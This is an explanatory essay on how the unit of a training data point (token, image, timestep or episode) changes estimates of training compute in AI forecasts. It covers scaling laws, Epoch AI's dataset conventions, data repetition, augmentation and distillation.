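# What counts as one data point in training: a word, an image or a whole game, and what it does to AI forecasts

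## What a data point is and why forecasts count them

Researchers use "data point" for the unit of training on which a machine-learning system gets feedback, and the size of that unit varies widely. Training corrects a language model at every token (a word or a piece of a word) and an image classifier once per picture, but it may correct a game-playing program only once per game, when the result is known. People who forecast what a future AI system will cost to train often begin by estimating how many data points it will need. An estimate of "a billion data points" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the unit, because a billion tokens make a small experiment by current standards, while a billion games, each thousands of moves long, make a very large one.

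### One step of training

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. The parameters start at random values, so the output is useless at first. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of a well-known 2020 forecast, Holden Karnofsky describes training as trial and error on a huge scale. In his example, the network goes through a million photographs labeled "dog" or "cat" and is adjusted along the way, and by the end it can tell dogs from cats.

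A single step of this process begins with an input, say a photograph of a dog. The network turns it into an output, perhaps a probability of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat". The training program compares the output with the label and computes an error, a number that is large when the correct answer got a low probability. It then works backwards through the chain of multiplications to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Together these numbers give the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would improve the model, judging only by this photograph.

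Another photograph would give a somewhat different direction, so the program computes gradients for a whole batch of examples, averages them, and then moves each parameter a small distance along the average. The next batch starts from the adjusted parameters. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, went through this cycle 300,000 times with 25,000 tokens in each batch, according to *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In total, the model processed 7.5 billion tokens during training.

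Training a model to play games requires a different source of correction, because usually nobody can supply the right answer for every move. In reinforcement learning, the model takes a series of actions, the situation changes after each one, and at some point the model receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One complete run, from the opening position to the result, is called an episode. The training program still computes a gradient and adjusts the parameters, but it makes actions more probable if a high reward followed them and less probable if a low reward did.

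A reward that comes after 200 moves does not show which of them earned it. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem. Training on a lost game can make a brilliant move less probable along with the blunder that lost the game, and these errors in assigning credit cancel out only over many games.

### Inputs, independent draws and pieces of feedback

The term "data point" can mean three things. It can mean an input, which is a single thing that enters the model and yields an output. It can mean an independent draw in the statistical sense, which is an example picked without regard to the others, so that knowing the others does not help to predict it. It can also mean a piece of feedback, which is one target or one reward against which the training program judges the output.

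A million labelled photographs usually count as a million data points, whichever meaning of the term is used. Each photograph is one input with one label, and it is also an independent draw if the collector did not photograph the same subject repeatedly.

A novel of 100,000 tokens is harder to count. A language model learning to predict the next token has a target at practically every position, so the novel holds about 100,000 inputs and about 100,000 pieces of feedback. But these are not 100,000 independent draws, because the same characters turn up in every chapter, the author has favourite words, and somebody who has read the first half can guess a good deal about the second. There is no agreed way to say how many independent draws the book is worth, though the number lies between one and 100,000.

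In a board game of 200 moves with a reward only at the end, the model receives 200 positions as inputs and one result as feedback. Each position differs from the one before by a single move, so all 200 together are worth little more than one independent sample as evidence of which player wins from a given position.

### Why noisy feedback takes more data points

The gradient from one data point is an estimate of the direction that would help on all the data. These estimates vary from one data point to another, and this variation is called gradient noise. Averaging B independent estimates divides the variance by B, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks by a factor of the square root of B.

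Suppose the gradient estimates from single data points scatter around the true gradient with a standard deviation ten times the gradient's size. A step along any one estimate would be nearly random. Averaging 100 estimates shrinks the noise to the size of the true gradient. If the standard deviation is a hundred times the gradient's size, the same accuracy takes 10,000 data points. Researchers summarize this relation in a single number, the gradient noise scale.

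Delayed reward can cause a large scatter. Suppose a game's final score is the sum of the effects of 100 decisions, each contributing equally and independently to its variance. Estimating the effect of one decision from the final score alone then involves about 100 times the variance of separate feedback on that decision, so it takes about 100 times as many games to reach the same precision. Real algorithms reduce this problem by learning to predict the result from positions in the middle of the game and using those predictions in place of the missing feedback.

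The rule also requires the estimates to be independent. If every pair has a correlation ρ, then B estimates are equivalent to only B / (1 + (B − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand estimates are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A thousand neighbouring positions from one game can therefore be a thousand inputs and still reduce the noise in the gradient very little.

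### From data points to computation

Forecasters care about these counts because processing more data points takes more computation, which costs money, as Ajeya Cotra explained in an interview with Daniel Filan. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Karnofsky summarises, estimated when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. It used as a proxy the date when somebody could afford the computation to train such an AI. Cotra's estimates of that computation span about 22 orders of magnitude. Three of the six estimation methods start from a network roughly the size of the human brain, and even these range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. The three differ mainly in the effective horizon length, Cotra's multiplier for how much experience the model must process per data point.

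Karnofsky puts the issue in terms of "tries". A million tries at a task that takes an hour need far more computing power than a million tries at a task that takes a second. But it is not obvious which tasks are long. A model could practise writing whole essays, or it could practise adding a good next sentence to a half-finished essay, and then write an essay by repeating this. Technical reviewers of the forecast found its attempt to estimate the computing power needed per try the most contentious part.

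The conversion from data to computation is much less contentious. When a token passes through a network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which yields the gradient, takes about twice as much again. Together that is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, hence the usual rule for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

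"Processed" includes repeats, so a text that goes through the network three times counts three times. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch AI counts only the active ones. The rule agrees well with estimates based on hardware use where both are available. *Records*, Epoch AI's field guide to its database of models, applies the rule to Llama 2-70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The result is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP when estimated from the chips and hours that Meta reported.

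The unit of feedback matters when the forecaster converts data points into tokens. This happens before the forecaster applies the formula, which doesn't depend on how often feedback arrives. For example, if a model with a billion parameters needed one data point per parameter, a ratio chosen only for round numbers, it would need a billion data points.

If a data point is a token, the model has to process a billion tokens, and training takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP. If a data point is an episode of 10,000 tokens with one reward at the end, the total rises to 10^13 tokens, and training requires 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that a V100, an older Nvidia chip, runs at 30% of its 125 trillion operations a second. At that rate, training on a single V100 would take just under two days if a data point is a token and about fifty years if it is an episode.

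Real models give another sense of this gap. Epoch AI's table of training runs lists the original Transformer at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP and Llama 2-7B, released six years later, at 8.4 × 10^22. With an episode of a million tokens, the toy model, still with a billion parameters, needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 7.3 × 10^24 listed for Google's PaLM 2.

The arithmetic is safe, but the assumption behind it is open to attack from both sides. It keeps the number of data points at one per parameter while each data point grows from one token to 10,000. An episode might teach more than a token does, in which case the model needs fewer of them. Its single reward might also be a far noisier guide than a next-token target, in which case it needs more. (The sum also covers only the training passes. If the model has to write the episodes itself, each token costs roughly another 2 FLOP per parameter.)

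### How Epoch AI records dataset size

A forecaster looking for past practice will probably end up at Epoch AI's database, because it lists training data for hundreds of models in one column. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, Epoch's analysis of an early version, says there is "no canonical way" to quantify data. Epoch's researchers considered bytes, but video and high-resolution images contain a lot of redundancy. Compressed bytes depend on the compression method, and measures from information theory are too hard to compute. The researchers settled on a concrete unit for each field and accepted the oddities, such as counting a 16 by 16 pixel picture and a 4K picture as one data point each.

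Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists the units, and an accompanying document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, explains the reasons for them. The examples below come from that document and the analysis of trends.

| Kind of training | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | image | ImageNet: 1.28 million |
| Image captioning | image with one caption | MSCOCO: 82,783 images with 5 captions each, so 413,915 |
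| Language modelling | word | GPT-3: 499 billion tokens, entered as 374 billion words |
| Speech recognition | word | 8 hours at 150 words a minute, so 72,000 |
| Games | timestep | 300 episodes of 20 timesteps, so 6,000 |

Only distinct data points count, so a second pass over the same text adds nothing, and neither do rotated or resized copies of an image. This makes the column unsuitable for direct use in the compute rule, which uses the number of data points processed. For GPT-3, Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which at 175 billion parameters implies about 295 billion tokens processed, compared with 499 billion in the dataset.

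The conventions are also less firm than they look in the table. For language, the guide prescribes words because the number of tokens depends on how a particular program splits the text. Yet the two Llama 2 models that Epoch AI lists have dataset sizes of 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion, although the training compute recorded for the smaller model is exactly what 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would give. Most likely, one entry is in words and the other in tokens, at the usual ratio of three words to four tokens. The guide's list of units may be out of date, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions a June 2024 revision of the section on dataset sizes.

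*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* counts translation data in words in one place and in sentence pairs in another, so the size of one English-French collection is either 850 million words or 36 million sentence pairs. Its worked example for speech recognition seems to contain an error. At the document's rate of 13,680 English words an hour, 11,940 hours of speech contain 163 million words, but the example uses a rate sixty times higher and gets 9.8 billion.

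The choice of unit usually matters little. Epoch AI gives even the values it marks "Confident" a range of a factor of three either way, and the difference between counting words and counting tokens falls within that range. The choice matters more for games, where it can change the count by a factor equal to the number of steps in an episode.

The researchers considered four units for reinforcement learning: timesteps, episodes, trajectories (stretches of play used for training) and the amount of information gained. Information gain appealed to them because an agent learns much more from some episodes than from others, which they connected with credit assignment, but nobody can work it out from a published paper. Episodes don't work as a general unit because some environments never end. The researchers chose timesteps, which appear in nearly every experiment and track the resources needed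 to generate the data. They call these considerations "quite subjective" and allow that other measures may be equally valid. Other papers on reinforcement learning don't settle the choice, since they use "data" for timesteps, trajectories and episodes alike.

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes the figures for a general audience, describes a data point as typically the smallest unit that triggers a model update during training. Taken literally, that unit would be a batch, since the program updates the parameters only after averaging over thousands of tokens. As a loose description of feedback, the definition suits language models, where each token provides its own correction, but not a game that gives a reward only at the end. The 300 episodes in the table count as 6,000 data points, but if each ended in a single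 win or loss, the model that played them received feedback only 300 times.

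## Predicting the next word: a target at every token

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token in existing text. The text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything.

### One short sentence

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might cut "The cat sat on the mat." into seven tokens: six words and the full stop. The model should predict "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on up to the full stop. That makes six targets, or seven if a marker for the start of the text comes before "The". *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) writes the general case as a sum of T − 1 errors for a text of T tokens. One pass over a text of thousands of tokens therefore yields practically as many error signals as there are tokens.

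The model makes all six predictions in a single pass. A Transformer bases each prediction only on the tokens before it, so the input can include "mat" without revealing it when the model has to predict that word. Each prediction also starts from the real text, whatever the model predicted earlier. If the model gave "dog" a high probability after "The", it still makes its next prediction from "The cat". Each error can therefore be traced to one prediction, which avoids the credit assignment problem of a single reward for a whole answer.

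A half-trained model might give the following probabilities, which are invented for the example.

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 1/64 | 6 |
| The cat | sat | 1/8 | 3 |
| The cat sat | on | 1/2 | 1 |
| The cat sat on | the | 1/2 | 1 |
| The cat sat on the | mat | 1/8 | 3 |
| The cat sat on the mat | . | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column is the cross-entropy, the standard error measure for language models. For a single token it depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the correct answer:

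loss in bits = −log₂ p

A probability of 1/8 is 1 halved three times, so the loss on "mat" is 3 bits. Doubling the probability of the correct token lowers the loss by one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The six losses add up to 15 bits, an average of 2.5 bits per token. Research papers often use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss (in nats) with respect to each score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The slope for "mat" is 1/8 − 1 = −7/8, and the slopes for all the other tokens add up to +7/8. Training therefore pushes the score of "mat" up and every other score down, with the strongest downward push on the wrong tokens that had the highest probabilities.

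### Bits received and bits learned

No model could get this loss down to zero. After "The cat sat on the", the next word could easily have been "sofa" or "floor", and a perfect model would have to divide its probability among them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs that separates this unavoidable part from the rest:

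loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term estimates the loss of an ideal predictor, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more data. For the researchers' 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 nats, or about 2.8 bits per token in total. If the fit is right, even an ideal predictor would still have 87% of this loss.

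So the number of bits a model receives is a poor measure of how much it learns. Each digit of a phone number on a web page carries more than three bits, but those bits add to the gradient noise and don't help the model predict the next phone number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a separate measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding what is simply unpredictable.

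The 87% is much less certain than the principle. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a related formula to models with 60 to 271 million parameters. Their estimate of the unavoidable loss was 0.5, the lowest value they had allowed. When they removed this limit, the estimate fell to between 0 and 0.3, and the formula fitted the runs equally well. Their tokenizer and data differ from those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the values aren't directly comparable, but fits to small models evidently can't determine the unavoidable loss.

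### Two scaling laws

The token became the standard unit of data largely through two studies of how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Both measured data in tokens and estimated training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The training text was 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, though some runs used as few as 22 million tokens. A standard run took 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The loss fell as a smooth power law as either parameters or data increased. Doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%, when nothing else limited performance.

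The researchers concluded from these curves that data should grow more slowly than models. A model eight times larger needed only about five times the data to avoid overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training text that make the model worse at predicting new text. Their advice for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute favored model size even more. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

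Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and reached a different answer. In their first method, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that loss plotted against size formed a curve with a clear lowest point. The third method used the formula above. All three indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times the data. By the first method, a model with a billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens and one with ten billion parameters on 205 billion, which is where the rule of thumb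 of 20 tokens per parameter comes from.

The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Programs usually lower it gradually during a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if the decline ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, set for about 130 billion tokens. They took the losses for shorter runs from partway through this schedule, which made those runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule of the right length. Most of their models were also much smaller.

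As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The researchers acknowledge that this was a single pair of large runs, and a few other details of the training differed too. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that the result also raised the data requirement in Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had assumed that the requirement would grow more slowly.

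### Why current models use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But companies also pay for every answer a model gives, and smaller models cost less to run, so developers now train small models on far more tokens per parameter than that. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Olmo 3 7B, trained on 6 trillion. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama and 860 for Olmo.

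Huang and colleagues collected training token and parameter counts for 257 base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning. Among models that use all their parameters on every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models below a billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and a hundred billion. Models that use only some of their parameters on each token had a median of 1,640 training tokens per active parameter. The sample includes only models whose developers report both counts, so it can't show what more secretive companies do.

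*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models for longer. Users may have a model attempt the same problem many times, which multiplies the compute needed for each answer. The paper mistakenly lists Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Training 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens gives about 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommended 20.

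When a forecaster starts from a model size, the assumed number of training tokens per parameter can matter more than most other details. At 20 tokens per parameter, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, as with Llama 3 8B, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a hundred times as much, even though the unit of feedback is a token in both cases.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate, even as a rule for training alone. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gives a recommended 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 61 per parameter. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the original estimate came from a different model family, tokenizer and data mixture than its own experiments, so 20 may not be the best ratio for its models. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*,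 Chai and Xiong (2026) got a ratio of about 25 from their own runs.

### Tokens or windows

GPT-3's training data can also be counted in windows, the stretches of text that a model processes at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens long, so its 300 billion training tokens make about 146 million windows. GPT-3 had 1.7 data points per parameter if a data point is a token, but fewer than one per thousand parameters if it is a window. The choice of unit doesn't change the training run or its cost, and readers of Cotra's forecast have argued over which unit suits GPT-3.

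The case for windows rests on the fact that neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Suppose the gradient estimates from every pair of tokens in a window had a correlation of 0.01. By the formula for correlated estimates, 2,048 tokens would then reduce the noise only as much as about 95 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.001 they would be equivalent to about 670. (These correlations are only illustrations.)

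But the formula concerns correlations between gradient estimates, which can be much weaker than correlations between words. If a model's probabilities were exactly right given all the preceding text, the remaining surprise at each token could not be predicted from the earlier tokens, so the gradients at different positions would be uncorrelated and every token would count in full. Real models are less accurate. One that gives chess terms too little probability will make much the same error throughout an article on chess, and many of its 2,048 corrections will repeat one another. The token is therefore probably a better unit late in training than early on, and better for familiar kinds of text than for unfamiliar ones.

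Kaplan and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale for their models and put the ideal batch size for the largest ones at one to two million tokens towards the end of training. This figure is often useful for planning, but it does not show whether a token or a window counts as one data point, because the same batch is also one to two thousand windows of 1,024 tokens. A direct test would compare batches with the same number of tokens, some made from many short extracts and others from a few long ones.

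### The same text in different tokens

A token is also less fixed than an image or a game, because its size depends on the tokenizer. The 16.2 billion words in Kaplan and colleagues' collection became 22.9 billion tokens, averaging about 4.2 bytes each. The researchers warn that some constants in their scaling laws have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer.

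Splitting "The cat sat on the mat." into single characters would give 23 tokens instead of seven, over three times as many targets but no more information. The model in the table has a total loss of 15 bits on everything after "The". If a character-level model gave the same text the same overall probability, its total loss would also be 15 bits, an average of 0.75 bits for each of the 20 characters. Most of its extra targets would be easy to predict, such as the "t" after "ma". Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often report bits per byte.

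*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) applied the same idea to the ratio of data to parameters. It varied the average number of bytes in a token and searched for the best model size and amount of data at each compute budget. The best number of bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant, while the best number of tokens per parameter changed with the tokenizer. If 20 tokens per parameter is best for a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, about ten would be best for one that averages eight. The paper recommends stating the ratio in bytes.

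*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two collections of the same size can differ in difficulty, duplication and the range of subjects they cover. Counting tokens or bytes doesn't measure these differences.

### More targets without more text

Some developers now give the model several targets at each position. In multi-token prediction, extra output modules predict tokens further ahead, so after "The cat" the model predicts "on" and "the" as well as "sat". With two extra predictions per position, the seven tokens of the example sentence yield 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 targets. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, MiMo and a method from Meta as examples of multi-token prediction in pre-training, the main phase of training on large amounts of text. The purpose is to learn more from each sample and to generate text faster, according to *Dynamic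 Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026).

By the strict definition of a data point as one piece of feedback, this would more than double the data. But the word "on" was already a target one position later, and the new target is the same word, predicted from less context. Predictions become harder with distance because they depend on all the words in between, which is why *FastMTP* (2025), a method for speeding up text generation, gives distant targets exponentially less weight. Adding more targets can also make results worse. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that in Meta's experiments, predicting four tokens ahead worked better for programming than predicting eight. A forecaster who counted each of these targets as a data point would overstate how much data had been collected.

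### A second pass over the same text

When training repeats text, the model processes more tokens but the collection stays the same size. The repeated tokens count in the compute rule but not in Epoch AI's dataset sizes. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model learns from them.

Even the early studies repeated some data. A standard run by Kaplan and colleagues processed about 131 billion tokens from a collection of 23 billion, which is nearly six passes. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, though less than one over most of its other sources.

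Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, were the first to put a value on repeated tokens in a scaling law. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion. They fitted the following formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

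effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of tokens in the original text, and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes to about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

The results for a few passes have held up. Huang and colleagues found that, for a model with 134 million parameters, four passes over the same data were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over fresh data, and that the loss kept falling through all four even when data was scarcest. But under the formula an extra pass always helps at least a little, so it can't represent cases where repetition does harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of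 web text. With the usual settings, adding passes eventually raised the loss, and the largest model did worse than one less than half its size. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such cases but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues then got better results from the same text by raising weight decay to as much as thirty times its usual value. This setting pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorization, and with the increase larger models did better again. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped more than putting the same number of parameters into one model. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination. The estimate compares two limits extrapolated to unlimited compute, so nobody has observed the full gain, but it suggests that these methods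 can get as much from 200 million tokens as the usual method gets from a billion.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repetition as having two effects. A repeated token still reduces the part of the loss that comes from too little data, but it also adds a penalty, which in their simplest version is proportional to

extra passes × parameters / different tokens

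The penalty therefore grows with the size of the model. For 500 million tokens of unique text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP of compute, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The researchers trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.2 bits per token lower. Raising the weight decay to ten times the usual value reduced the penalty by about 70%, which fits what Kim and colleagues had found.

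Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats more directly. For models with 23 to 361 million parameters, they compared each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text to find how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes when the model processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues implies a slower decline, with repeats still worth 63% of fresh tokens on average after sixteen passes. The newer figures don't depend on a fitted curve in the same way, but they come from small models with one set of training settings, and better settings would probably raise them.

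*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating data can work better than adding new data when models are fine-tuned on long written-out solutions to problems. An estimate from pre-training of how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one may therefore mislead a forecaster who applies it to later stages of training.

The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong changed only the order, keeping the model, the number of different tokens and the number of passes fixed. Going over one part of the text several times before moving on to the next gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the repeats over the whole run. By comparison, Chinchilla's total loss on most kinds of text in a standard test collection was between 0.5 and 0.9 bits per byte.

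## Classifying images: one label for a whole picture

An image classifier gets one target per photograph, however many pixels the photograph has. The best-known training set for this task, drawn from the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen utensils.

### Ten bits per photograph

A label that identifies one of 1,000 equally common classes carries log₂ 1000 bits, or about 10. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 colour values (one each for red, green and blue at every pixel). At eight bits per value, the photograph takes up 1.2 million bits before compression. A higher-resolution version would take up more, but its label would still carry about 10 bits.

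Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, as language models do. An untrained classifier has a loss of about 10 bits per label, much higher than Chinchilla's average loss of about 2.8 bits per token of text. But each photograph has only one label, while a page of text has hundreds of tokens.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They argued that it overfitted because each photograph's label supplied only ten bits, too few to pin down so many parameters. The labels total about 13 million bits, or roughly one bit for every five parameters. The argument is rough, because many parameter settings classify pictures equally well and the labels don't have to single one out. The network still did considerably better than earlier ones. Its first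 guess was wrong on 39.7% of the test photographs, and the correct class was missing from its top five guesses on 18.9%.

The compute rule for language models, six times the parameters times the data points, gives much too low a figure for a convolutional network when each photograph counts as one data point. The network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so one parameter can take part in thousands of multiplications per photograph. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, suggest measuring a model's size in FLOP per forward pass when comparing networks that reuse their parameters to very different degrees.

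### Cropped and mirrored copies

To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs. A window of 224 by 224 pixels fits into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels at 1,089 positions, and mirroring doubles the number, so one photograph yields over 2,000 versions. Each version is a new input, but all of them share the original photograph's label, and they are far from independent samples. Epoch AI leaves such copies out of its dataset sizes.

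Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the value of altered copies by asking how many additional real pictures would have raised accuracy by the same amount. They trained a standard convolutional network on subsets of a collection of about 200,000 small pictures in ten classes, with and without alterations, and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of pictures for each method. The value of a method is then

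extra pictures = pictures needed without alterations for the same accuracy − pictures actually used

With 50,000 originals, the strongest method was worth about 100,000 extra pictures. Each original was therefore worth about three, although the network could be shown a different version of it on every pass. The method applied a random choice from 14 changes of colour and shape, as well as crops and mirroring. Its benefit fell quickly as the researchers added originals, because the altered pictures don't look quite like real ones. Mirroring alone gave a smaller benefit that lasted longer, up to about 350,000 originals, though that figure comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond the size of the collection.

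A few altered copies of each picture provided most of the gain. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced every original with a single heavily altered copy, but two or four such copies per original helped as much as adding a substantial number of new pictures. The benefit also depended on the test. On pictures with artificial corruptions, the strongest alterations helped more than any number of additional ordinary pictures, which don't prepare a network for corrupted ones.

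*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) reports a similar comparison on another collection of small pictures. Once half of the training samples were independent pictures, an altered copy was almost as useful as another independent picture. But the researchers object to treating copies as simply more data. Suppose most cows in a collection face right. A network may learn to recognize right-facing cows and merely memorize the few that face left. Adding mirrored copies evens out the numbers, so the network learns to recognize both. In this example, a mirrored copy helps because it corrects an imbalance, and it would add much less to a balanced collection. The researchers prove a version of this effect, but only for a two-layer network and idealized data.

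In these experiments, the number of copies needed to match the benefit of one original varied with the number of originals, the kind of alteration, the network and the test, so a forecaster can't apply a single ratio to other collections.

### A teacher's probabilities instead of a label

The feedback can also change while the inputs stay the same. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained new models on the output of already trained models, a method they called distillation. The new model, or student, learns to match the probabilities that the trained model, or teacher, gives to all the classes. These probabilities are called soft targets, while ordinary labels are called hard targets.

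Their most striking experiment used speech. The network had 85 million parameters and classified sound in steps of ten milliseconds, choosing among 14,000 labels for fragments of speech sounds. Its input was a stretch of 26 such steps, and it had to label the 21st. About 2,000 hours of English yielded some 700 million training examples. (Epoch AI, which counts speech in words, would put the same recordings at only about 27 million data points.)

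The researchers trained this network on all the data, then on 3% of it with ordinary labels, and finally on 3% with probabilities from a teacher trained on the full set.

| Examples | Targets | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 million | Labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| About 20 million | Labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| About 20 million | Teacher's probabilities | 65.4% | 57.0% |

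With labels alone, the model trained on the smaller set overfit severely. Its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and dropped sharply as training continued. With soft targets, the student settled at 57.0% with no need to stop training early, within two percentage points of the network trained on about 35 times as many examples.

One reason is that soft targets contain more information. A label chosen from 14,000 classes carries at most about 14 bits, while the teacher gives a probability for every class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still one many times higher than "carrot". The label "BMW" leaves out this similarity between cars and trucks, so a student trained only on labels would have to learn it from many pictures.

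Soft targets also reduce gradient noise. Suppose a kind of sound belongs to one class 70% of the time and to another 30%. Each label names only one class, so the targets for similar sounds jump between 0 and 1. It takes 84 labeled examples to estimate the 70% with a standard error of five percentage points. A teacher that has learned the correct proportions gives 0.7 and 0.3 every time, so the gradients vary less between examples.

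When the teacher is nearly certain, its small probabilities hardly affect the loss. The researchers therefore divided all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

zᵢ is the score of class i. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, so the differences among the unlikely classes matter more. The student trains at the same T as the teacher and uses T = 1 after training.

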